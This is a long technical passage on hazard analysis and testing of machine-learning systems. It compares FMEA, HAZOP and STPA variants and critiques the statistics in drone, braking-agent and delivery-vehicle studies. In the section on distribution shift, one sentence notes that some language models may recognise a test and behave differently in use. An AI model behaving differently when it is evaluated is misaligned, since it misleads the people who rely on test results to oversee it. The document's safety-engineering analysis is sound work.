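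The car industry recognised the problem some time ago. Quality Digest (2020) explains that older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American industry body, advised in its manual, AIAG (2008), against relying mainly on the RPN. In 2019, it and its German counterpart replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority, which SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced. The team looks up its three ranks in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and gets a rating of high, medium or low. A high rating requires either further action or a written explanation of why the existing controls are enough.

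Both of SMIRK's failures have a high Action Priority, so missing a pedestrian now ranks equal to giving needless warnings instead of below it.

Barsalou simulated 10,000 random sets of ranks to compare how much work each system would create. An RPN of 100 or more, a common threshold for action, came up in 51 per cent of cases and a high Action Priority in 32 per cent. A team using that RPN threshold would have passed over 249 high-priority cases. Teams that also act on medium priorities would save no work. These percentages may not hold for real projects, where ranks are not random.

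Action Priority still depends heavily on the team's estimates. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, the priority is high if the detection rank is 7 or more, medium at 5 or 6, and low at 4 or less. A team that trusts its tests too much could move the missed pedestrian from high to low by giving it too low a detection rank, without improving the network. An occurrence of 1 always gives a low priority, even if the failure can kill someone.

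### Unknown rates, hazards without failures and interactions

For a learned component, the occurrence rank is often little more than a guess. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes only 20 people in dark clothes, and the network detects all of them. A network that misses 14 per cent of such people would still detect all 20 about one time in twenty. On the medical scale, any rate above 5 per cent means "failures inevitable," but the team could take the perfect score to mean "failure unlikely." HAZOP does not require a rate for every deviation, but a team using it faces the same uncertainty when deciding which rows to act on first.

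Some researchers have trained models to do the scoring. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one that used historical and operating data to predict faults in industrial equipment with about 95 per cent accuracy. A newly trained network has no such history. Automatic scoring could make the ranks more consistent without making them correct.

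Both methods can also miss hazards that arise when the network works as specified. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. If someone has fallen in the road and the network reports nothing, it has met its requirements, so an FMEA based on them has no failure to list. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that HAZOP assumes danger comes from deviations from the design or operating intentions. Here the design itself leaves the fallen person out. Both methods could miss an accurate reading of a removed lane marking for the same reason. A HAZOP team is more likely to notice the fallen person if it writes the deviation as "no detection of a person" instead of "no detection of an upright pedestrian."

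Another weakness of FMEA is that it does not consider failures that result from several events together, as Barsalou notes. In the example above, needless warnings received a severity of 5 because a false alarm is only annoying. But an annoyed driver may switch the system off, so that it cannot brake for a pedestrian the driver has not seen, and neither row of the FMEA includes this sequence.

Analysts can find some combinations of failures with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures together lead to one unwanted event. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments* uses HAZOP and fault trees together. But a fault tree contains only the events that analysts think to include, and they may leave out a driver turning off an irritating device because that is not a failure in the usual sense. STPA instead starts from the interactions between people, software and machinery.

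### Cost and clarity

Defenders of the older methods reply that they take less effort and are easier to understand. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out than STPA and clearer to communicate. They cite *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021), which applies the four methods to an automatic emergency braking system. That study used a framework for predicting whether people will accept a technology, so it is better evidence of how usable the methods are than of how many hazards each one finds.

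VDA QMC argues that FMEA saves money because a company can start each new analysis from an earlier one, and because a fault found early in development costs less than a recall. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures, and VDA QMC sells FMEA training. Schmitt's team adds that safety assessors already know how to read FMEA forms.

HAZOP can become time-consuming too. The underwater vehicle study had 11 nodes. If each node had three attributes and the team applied seven guide words to each attribute, it would have 231 deviations to discuss. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns about the growing number of deviations and about how much the results depend on the analysts' skill. Narrowing the study saves time but can change its conclusions. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied FMEA and STPA to the development of image-generating models, warns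 that results can differ drastically depending on the scope.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that existing methods of failure analysis still apply to machine learning. According to the paper, faults in training are peculiar to machine learning but can only make the component give wrong outputs more often, and ordinary programs also fail mostly by giving wrong outputs. This argument does not help with unknown failure rates or with correct outputs that are dangerous. But it holds for the HAZOP table of SMIRK's output, because the team can work out the effect of each deviation without knowing how the network reached its answer. A carmaker that buys its network from a supplier and cannot inspect the training data could still draw up such a table.

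## Examining the whole system with STPA

The FMEA of the emergency braking system had no row for a driver who tires of needless warnings and switches the system off. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, can find such sequences because it covers the driver, the program and the brakes together. Engineers have used it in aviation, defence and nuclear power. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysts have recently begun to apply it to the most advanced AI models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that the results could help developers decide which levels of capability require new safeguards.

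### Accidents as inadequate control

Older methods mostly trace a chain of events that begins when a part fails or deviates from its design. STPA uses a different accident model, in which a loss occurs because nothing kept the system within its safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas call safety "a dynamic control problem rather than a failure prevention problem." In this model, a component failure is only one of many ways to lose control.

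Their account of the Mars Polar Lander shows the difference. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software requirements. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but the software treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

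Control in this sense always involves a loop in which a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses its actions using a control algorithm, which is its set of decision rules, and a process model, which is its internal representation of the state of the process. Control can fail at any point in the loop. In another of the handbook's examples, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight forward dip of an aircraft coming to a stop, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Adding the missing feedback solved the problem, which stronger pedals would have hidden.

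### The steps of an STPA

The analyst first identifies losses, hazards and constraints, as for the lane-keeping car. Two hazards from earlier examples also apply to a car with emergency braking: being too close to a person to stop, and slowing too abruptly for the traffic behind.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. The driver can steer, brake and switch the emergency system on or off. The braking program can warn the driver and apply the brakes. The driver sees the road and hears the warnings, while the program receives radar and camera data. Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw. For example, if no light shows that the emergency system is off, a driver who switched it off last week gets no feedback that it is still off.

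The analyst then takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways for this to happen, shown here for one command from the program and one from the driver:

| Type of unsafe control action | Program's "brake" command | Driver's "switch off" command |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Program does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | Driver does not switch the system off when a damaged camera keeps causing hard braking in traffic |
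| Given | Program brakes hard when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind | Driver switches the system off before driving among pedestrians |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Program brakes for a pedestrian only after the car is too close to stop | Driver switches the system off while it is braking for a pedestrian |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Program releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian | Does not apply, because the driver presses the button once |

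Every unsafe control action on the list needs a context, because an action such as braking is not unsafe in itself. Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. A command that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction belongs under "given." Leveson and Thomas also keep an unsafe control action on the list when a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may not work.

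Next, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The driver might switch the system off because posters at a bus stop keep setting off the warnings. The driver's process model is now that the system is always wrong, so the driver leaves it off on a later trip when it would have been right. A program can have a faulty process model too. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's wheel-speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The automatic brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake.

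Other scenarios start from a correct command that has no effect, such as braking on a wet runway. The analyst should always write out the whole sequence of events, because a bare list of causes, such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power," turns the analysis back into an FMEA. Many newcomers get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

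Analysts turn the results into requirements. Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller, such as "Program must not release the brakes while the car is moving towards a pedestrian." The scenario about the posters suggests two more requirements. The system must switch itself on again whenever the car starts, and needless warnings must be rare enough for drivers to tolerate.

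People disagree about how much work STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas report that it cost much less than traditional methods in the comparisons they know of, but they developed STPA and give no figures. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, call it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and they tried to reduce the effort with a language model, GPT-4o. For a simple program that recommends hiking trails, they got 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Identifying the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. Some are useful, such as recommending a trail during dangerous conditions. Others, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard," describe a missing solution rather than a hazardous state, so someone who can tell the two apart still has to check the list.

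### What a learned controller changes

To write loss scenarios, the analyst has to work out how a controller makes decisions. In a conventional brake controller, an engineer can find the line of code that takes zero wheel speed to mean the aircraft has stopped. A trained policy has no such line, because its decision rules and whatever serves as its model of the world are spread over the same weights. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that STPA assumes an analyst can isolate individual control actions and the contexts in which they occur, and that this is hard to do with a reinforcement learning agent.

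Checking every situation is impractical, even for a small agent. In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to brake for pedestrians in a simulator. Its network has only 15 inputs: the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position in two directions, each at five successive moments. Dividing each input into ten levels would give 10¹⁵ combinations, and checking a million per second would take about 32 years. Many of those combinations could never occur, but an agent that uses a camera has far more inputs.

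Most of the analysis still applies, however. The analyst can list unsafe control actions at the network's output, as in the table above, without knowing how the network works. Scenarios that involve a blocked sensor, a weak brake or an inattentive driver don't depend on the network's internals either. But the analysis lacks an explanation of why the network would give the wrong command when its inputs are right.

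An analyst can leave the network as a closed box and use STPA to examine everything around it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a planned flight test in which a network trained by reinforcement learning would fly one aircraft into formation with another. A separate program checks each of the network's commands. If a command would bring the two aircraft too close together or take the network's aircraft out of the test area, the program replaces that command with the nearest safe one. A second monitor can hand control to a safety pilot, who can also take over at any time.

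Hobbs and colleagues analyse the program that checks the network in much more detail than the network itself. They attribute unsafe commands from the network to one cause, training that does not consider safety constraints. For unsafe commands from the checking program, they give nine causes, including a false position report and a speed in feet per second where the next component expects knots. Each of the nine leads to a testable requirement.

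The approach protects only against hazards written into the checking program. The turbulent jet wash behind the lead aircraft can cause a loss of control, but the program does not check for it, so the pilot has to watch for it. The analysis also found that the crew could switch the program off and then on again when the aircraft was already too close to the lead aircraft. For a system with no pilot, or a hazard that cannot be expressed as a simple boundary, the analyst needs to learn more about the network itself.

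### DeepSTPA: adding the development process and the network's layers

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Qi, Dong and colleagues surveyed earlier work and then extended STPA in two directions. They searched titles and abstracts for papers that combined STPA with machine learning or robotics, found 144, and kept 31, of which 11 concerned autonomous vehicles. In 17 of the 31, researchers modified STPA or combined it with another method, and in four they used the results to create test cases.

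All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. None looked at anything smaller than a whole component. Qi and colleagues see both as gaps, because a network's mistake may come from its data, training or design, and observing the mistake in operation may not reveal which.

DeepSTPA keeps the usual STPA steps but adds loops to the control structure for preparing the data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model. For a reinforcement learning agent, preparing the data becomes preparing the simulator and the reward function. The developers are the controllers in these loops, and test results are part of their feedback. DeepSTPA also treats each layer of the network as a step that can go wrong. The idea resembles the three-level HAZOP from the same research group.

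The development loops fit within existing STPA, since a sample control structure by Leveson and Thomas for a regulated industry already has one side for development and another for operation. The survey therefore shows a gap in how people had applied STPA more than a limit of the method. That gap is worth closing because many causes of unexpected behaviour arise before a model is in use.

The case study applies DeepSTPA to the braking agent of Chae's team. At each step, the agent's network estimates the future reward for each of four actions: no braking, or weak, medium or strong braking. It then picks the action with the highest estimate. DeepSTPA lists these as unsafe control actions:

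| Entry | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| Incomplete reward function | Preparing the simulator |
| Wrong training settings | Training |
| Agent does not give the correct braking action | Operation |
| Convolutional layer, which scans an image through a small window, uses too large a window or step | Inside the network |
| Estimated reward differs from the true highest reward | Inside the network |

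Only the entry about operation comes close to the usual form, but it gives no context. The two entries about the inside of the network are causes, which Leveson and Thomas warn against mixing with unsafe control actions. Mixing them causes a practical problem here, because a reader can't tell from "too large a window" which situation on the road would become dangerous.

The entry about the convolutional layer also doesn't fit the system. The network Chae and colleagues used has no such layer, since its input is 15 numbers and not an image. One recommended remedy, replaying stored experience during training, was already in place. Their agent kept 10,000 past steps and a separate "trauma memory" of 1,000 steps from rare events such as collisions. An analyst can easily produce entries like these by listing typical faults of neural networks without checking them against the actual design.

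The entry about the reward function is more promising, but it needs to be specific. The agent's reward at each step is

reward = −(0.001d² + 0.1) × (drop in speed) − (0.01v² + 100, if there is a collision)

where d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The part with d discourages braking too early. The collision penalty grows with speed because the designers wanted the agent to slow down even when it could not avoid hitting someone.

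At low speeds, the reward does not encourage braking. Suppose the car is moving at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour) and can no longer avoid the pedestrian. Slowing to 4 metres per second reduces the collision penalty by 0.01 × (25 − 16), or 0.09 points, but the penalty for braking is more than 0.10 points, so the reward favours not braking. At 60 kilometres per hour and a distance of 10 metres, slowing by 1 metre per second reduces the collision penalty by about 0.32 points and adds a braking penalty of 0.20, so the reward favours braking.

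The analyst can now write a proper entry: "Agent does not brake when the car is moving at 18 kilometres per hour or less and can no longer avoid a pedestrian." This is a prediction from the formula, not an observed behaviour, and it would matter only when someone steps out very close to a slow car. Chae's team ran 10,000 simulated trials for each time to collision and reported collisions only at the shortest times. The agent braked fully in those trials, but the initial speeds were high, and the reward favours braking at high speeds. A test at low speed would show whether the agent fails to brake, and correcting the formula would take a few minutes.

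DeepSTPA's own evaluation is limited. Qi and colleagues rate it as identifying hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as doing so "partially," though they also rate DeepSTPA as more difficult and time-consuming. Their baseline is Sun, Li and Zio's analysis of an emergency braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators, so the evaluation does not compare the two methods on the same learned agent. A larger diagram also gives the analyst more commands to examine, which makes a longer list of findings almost certain, but it is not known whether the longer list would prevent more accidents.

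### RL-STPA: dividing the mission and disturbing the agent

Senczyszyn and colleagues make no attempt to explain the network from its parts. Their method, RL-STPA, replaces the control structure with a division of the agent's mission into phases, and it relies on experiments to find loss scenarios. (STPA-RL, despite its similar name, is a different method that uses reinforcement learning to search for scenarios in an ordinary STPA.)

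Developers first train the agent on the whole mission with a single reward function, so that it can learn behaviour that spans several phases. Analysts then test it one phase at a time, scoring each phase separately. They can divide the mission into phases by time, by expert judgement, or by grouping situations in which the network's internal activity looks similar. For each phase they list unsafe control actions, then disturb the agent step by step and record where it fails. Suggested disturbances include noisy sensors, a view up to half blocked, commands delayed by up to five steps, fog, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The failures lead either to limits on when the agent may operate or to changes in its training, and the cycle then repeats.

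The worked example is the simulated package-delivery drone, modelled on the palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0 research drone, which flies through a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. The three hazards given earlier are too little separation from obstacles (H-1), failure to reach the destination (H-2), and failure to recover from an excessive manoeuvre (H-3).

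After 20 million steps of training, the researchers divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, with these unsafe control actions:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agent does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching | H-1 |
| Given | Agent makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle | H-3 |
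| Too early, too late or out of order | Agent starts avoiding too late to pass safely | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | Agent does not avoid strongly enough to keep a safe distance | H-1 |

Treating "obstacle avoidance" as a single control action keeps the table manageable, although the task is made up of many small commands. The last row should be about duration, but it mistakenly lists avoiding too weakly, which is a matter of strength and belongs under "given." A correct entry would cover the possibility that the drone turns back towards its target while it is still beside the tree. The table also omits avoiding a real obstacle too strongly, which the researchers saw in their tests with wind.

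In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach the same distance on the other side. The researchers ran 20 episodes per condition:

| Obstacle | Wind (metres per second) | Successful episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 11 of 20 | 55% |
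| One tree | 18 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 18 of 20 | 90% |

The tests showed that the drone's performance gets much worse at some wind speed between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, and that adding two trees causes failures even in still air. A single average over the whole mission could have hidden both weaknesses.

The explanation of the failures is weaker. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute them mainly to the agent not avoiding strongly enough, but this is the unsafe control action itself, and a loss scenario should explain why it happened. They later conclude that training had included too little disturbance, which is plausible. Asking the usual STPA questions about the rest of the control loop would suggest other possible causes, and would not require inspecting the network's internals. The drone has a laser scanner, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but the paper lists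 no wind sensor, so the agent may notice a gust only after the drone has started to drift. More training might help it react to that drift. The motors may also be too weak to hold the drone's course in strong wind, which more training would not fix.

### The claim that the drone is safe in light wind

From these results, Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This conclusion is inconsistent with their own hazard list. In the easiest condition tested, with one tree and no wind, the drone completed all 20 episodes but came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, which is hazard H-1. The paper counts these runs as successes.

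The agent violated the paper's own constraint in still air, though the researchers note that no loss followed. A hazard counts even without a loss, because conditions may be worse next time. On the same flight path, a swaying branch or a small error in the laser scanner could cause a collision.

They had a suitable measure available. For this phase they defined a penalty based on the distance to the obstacle:

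penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance) / 0.25

A drone that passes 0.20 metres from the tree scores −1, and one that touches it scores −5. The published results give only success rates, which depend on whether the drone got past the tree. Reporting this score, or the smallest distance in each episode, would have shown how serious the violations were and whether they got worse in stronger wind. An analyst using RL-STPA should count a run as a failure if any of the listed hazards occurs.

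The limit of 4.5 metres per second would be doubtful even if success were the right measure. One of the 20 episodes at that wind speed failed. If the drone had a 95 per cent chance of passing each tree, and each attempt were independent, it would pass ten trees in a row only about 60 per cent of the time, and a forest contains more than ten. Twenty episodes are also too few to establish the rate.

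The tests also changed one condition at a time. The success rate fell to 90 per cent with three trees in still air and to 95 per cent with one tree in light wind, but the paper does not report a test with three trees in light wind. It also gives no results for landing, when a gust could push the drone into the ground. The requirement that obstacles match those in training rules out most real forests, where the drone is meant to work. The results do support a decision not to fly this agent in wind of 9 metres per second.

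The researchers then changed the training by adding stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They leave the outcome to future work, citing lack of space, so the paper doesn't show whether either change helped. The only worked example therefore gives no evidence that feeding hazards back into training, one of RL-STPA's three main contributions, works.

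Retraining could also create new problems. An agent with a heavy penalty for approaching trees might hover at the edge of the forest and never deliver its package (H-2). The team would need to repeat the tests for every phase, including those the drone had passed, and include some wind speeds that were not used in retraining. Otherwise a better score could mean only that the agent had learned to handle the five wind levels in the test.

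DeepSTPA's development loops would be useful here, because the drone tests have produced a specific failure to trace back. If the drone fails in wind of 9 metres per second, the analyst can ask who chose the simulator's wind range and what that person knew about the forest. The unsafe control action might be "Developer starts training with a wind range narrower than the drone will fly in." A likely loss scenario is that nobody gave the developer any wind measurements, and the matching requirement is to collect them before training begins.

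## Testing the trained system and reading the results

Hazard analysis produces a list of dangerous situations, but it doesn't show which of them the trained network handles badly. For example, only a test can confirm that the pedestrian-braking agent fails to brake at low speed, as the analysis predicted. A network may also fail in situations that nobody listed, so testers have to search for new failures as well as check the predicted ones.

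The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. One reason it gives is that small changes in input can alter the output. Another is that developers keep changing the system. Both make it hard to generalise from any one test.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* distinguishes debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. A search that finds 40 failures in 100 tests may be excellent debugging, but it doesn't mean that the system will fail 40 per cent of the time in use.

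### A delivery vehicle and its three requirements

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present AMLAS-RL, a six-stage procedure for building a safety argument for a reinforcement learning agent. Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. It has to avoid one obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones, where the goods may suffer damage. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The team set three requirements:

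- The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

The 20-step limit came from a HAZOP, which found that about 20 steps in total put the goods at substantial risk. The success rate came from knowledge of the task, and the collision limit reflects the danger to people who have to recover a damaged vehicle.

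The developers tested the finished agent in 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, then ran 500 random trials and 250 trials that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour.

| | Required | Developers' trials | Random trials | Trials near obstacle | Mathematical model |
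|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the results generally meet the requirements, but that the vehicle fails to meet the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise revising the training and test plans. The advice is sound, but the figures don't fully support their conclusions.

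### What the vehicle's results show

Another 500 random trials would give a slightly different success rate. If p is the observed share and n is the number of trials, the true rate usually lies within

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. For a success rate of 60.8 per cent in 500 trials, the interval runs from about 56 to 65 per cent, so the trials do not show that the vehicle succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time. A vehicle with a true rate of 58 per cent would do at least this well in about one in nine sets of 500 trials. If the true rate is 60.8 per cent, the team would need roughly 10,000 trials to show that it is above 60 per cent.

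The same uncertainty applies to the drop from 60.8 to 57.6 per cent near the obstacle. The interval for those 250 trials runs from about 51 to 64 per cent, so the drop could be due to chance. For collisions, the interval in the random trials runs from about 3 to 7 per cent, well below the limit of 10 per cent. Near the obstacle it runs from about 4 to 11 per cent, so those trials do not show that the system meets the limit there.

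The requirement on unsafe zones limits each mission to 20 steps in them, but the team compared this limit with an average. If four of every five missions spend 5 steps in the zones and the fifth spends 58, the average is 15.6, almost the same as in the random trials, even though one mission in five goes far over the limit. A collision also ends a trial early, so the recorded time in the zones can be misleadingly short. The team should count the missions that exceed 20 steps. It could also start some trials inside an unsafe zone, since a start near the obstacle mainly tests a different hazard.

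In the random trials, the vehicle reached its destination 60.8 per cent of the time and hit the obstacle 5.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining third or so it did neither, presumably because its energy ran out. Successful missions in the developers' trials ended with an average of 161 of the 250 units of energy left. The vehicle therefore tends to arrive early or not at all, which suggests that it gets stuck or wanders. Even without a collision, someone has to retrieve a stranded vehicle, and a larger battery might not prevent many of these failures.

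A reviewer should also ask for the raw counts and the program. A collision rate of 7.56 per cent is impossible in exactly 1,000 trials, because it would mean 75.6 collisions. The printed reward formula subtracts a cost that is already negative, so a collision would earn the agent 10 points. The low collision rate suggests this is only a misprint, but the same error in the program would train a vehicle to crash.

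### How much a clean record shows

Testers of a safer system may see no failures at all. Suppose the system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one run fails, the limit comes from adding the probabilities of no failure and exactly one failure:

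(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For large n, its solution is about 4.7/n.

| Runs | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

The first row applies to the forest drone, which got past a tree in all 20 runs in still air and in 19 of 20 in light wind. The 20 successful runs in still air are consistent with a failure rate of one in seven.

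To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes 30 seconds, one simulator would need nearly three years. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that cannot accept more than one crash in 100 million miles, and conclude that it would have to drive at least that far. For 95 per cent confidence, it would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash, because a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of completing that distance without one.

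This calculation holds only if the test runs are a fair sample of the runs in service, and a distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose three million clean test runs include no roadworks, but one in 1,000 real trips does, and the car fails on half of those. The true failure rate is 500 in a million, although the test record supports a limit of one in a million. More runs in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Retraining also resets the count of clean runs to zero. Some language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in use.

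### Starting from the hardest situations

Random testing wastes most of its runs on situations that the agent handles easily. The simplest remedy is to start runs in states where trouble seems most likely, as the verification team did near the obstacle. The hazard list is a good source of such states.

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes a procedure called Prior Random Testing. The tester first guesses which value of each setting will be hardest for the agent, such as the highest starting speed. The program then generates tests that favour those values but also fill gaps between earlier tests, in case the guess is wrong. In one task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The researchers expected failures when the car started at the bottom with no speed, but the failures occurred when it started somewhat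 to one side. Prior Random Testing needed an average of 444 tests to find the first failure, compared with 2,177 for random testing and 96 for the best rival method.

The four rival methods did much worse in two of the four tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, where all of them needed more tests than random testing to find a failure. Three of the methods mainly search for runs in which the agent's reward drops. A well-trained agent that balances a pole earns the same full reward in every successful run, so its reward can't guide the search towards a failure. Testers who use a sophisticated method should also run random tests, to check that the method helps on their own system.

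A system that passes the hardest tests can still fail easier ones, though engineers often assume otherwise. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that this assumption was wrong for eight automated driving programs, some of which failed in a less critical situation after succeeding in a more critical one. Testers therefore need to include ordinary situations too.

### Adaptive stress testing

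Some failures depend on a sequence of events more than on the starting state. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences by adding an opponent that chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn. The simulator then computes what happens next. The opponent earns reward for causing a failure, for getting close to one, and for choosing disturbances that are likely in real life. Without the reward for likely disturbances, it would mostly find absurd cases, such as a car that swerves into the system's path at the last moment.

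In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each. In 18 of the encounters they found a near-collision, which they defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

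The 18 per cent applies to the search and gives little indication of the risk in flight. In nearly six million ordinary simulations with a later version, about one encounter in 5,700 ended in a near-collision. Many of the cases the search found also required unusual behaviour, such as a pilot first steering against the system's instruction. But a search with three aircraft found a design problem. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

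Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor side by side and rewarded the opponent for near-collisions that happened only with the new system. They searched 2,700 encounters and found such cases in 10. This variant suits retrained agents because it searches for situations where the new version is worse than the old one.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to find failures that no system could have avoided and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the opponent's reward and found a wider range of failures.

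The approach is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems without access to their internal workings. *ROBOGATE* (2026) uses a different method because it tests robot policies under fixed settings rather than sequences. It concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure, then fits a risk formula from which engineers can derive operating limits.

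### Search-based testing of agents

Search-based testing improves a set of tests over many rounds, keeping the most promising and altering or combining them. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes STARLA, which does this with whole episodes, meaning runs of the agent from start to finish.

The search method first groups states in which the agent expects similar future reward from each action. A separate model learns from past episodes which groups tend to occur in failures. The search then cuts two episodes at points where they pass through the same group and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It favours combinations that the model predicts are likely to fail, then runs them to check whether they fail.

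In the pole-balancing task, where a failure meant the cart left its track, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789 with the same number of runs. In a version of the valley task, the figures were 466 and 390. These run counts leave out the random episodes that STARLA starts from. When Zolfagharian included them, STARLA's advantage shrank from 32 to 25 per cent in the first task and from 19 to 11 per cent in the second.

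The joined episodes may not be fully realistic. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the planned episode, STARLA gives it the stored state instead of the current one to return it to the plan. The two states are usually similar, and Zolfagharian compares the difference to sensor noise. Testers should still confirm each important failure by running the agent from the start without these substitutions.

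STARLA's results can also help explain failures. Zolfagharian used them to derive simple rules about which groups of states occur in failing episodes. The rules identified failures with a typical precision of 96 to 99 per cent. An analyst can examine the situations such a rule covers and use them to write a loss scenario.

### Learning from weaker agents

A search that learns from failures has few examples to learn from when the finished agent almost never fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used the training log, which records the starting conditions of failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a network on this log to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted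 chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

One agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated human body standing, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, which is more than the agent needed for training. The guided search typically found a failure within 33 episodes. This took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

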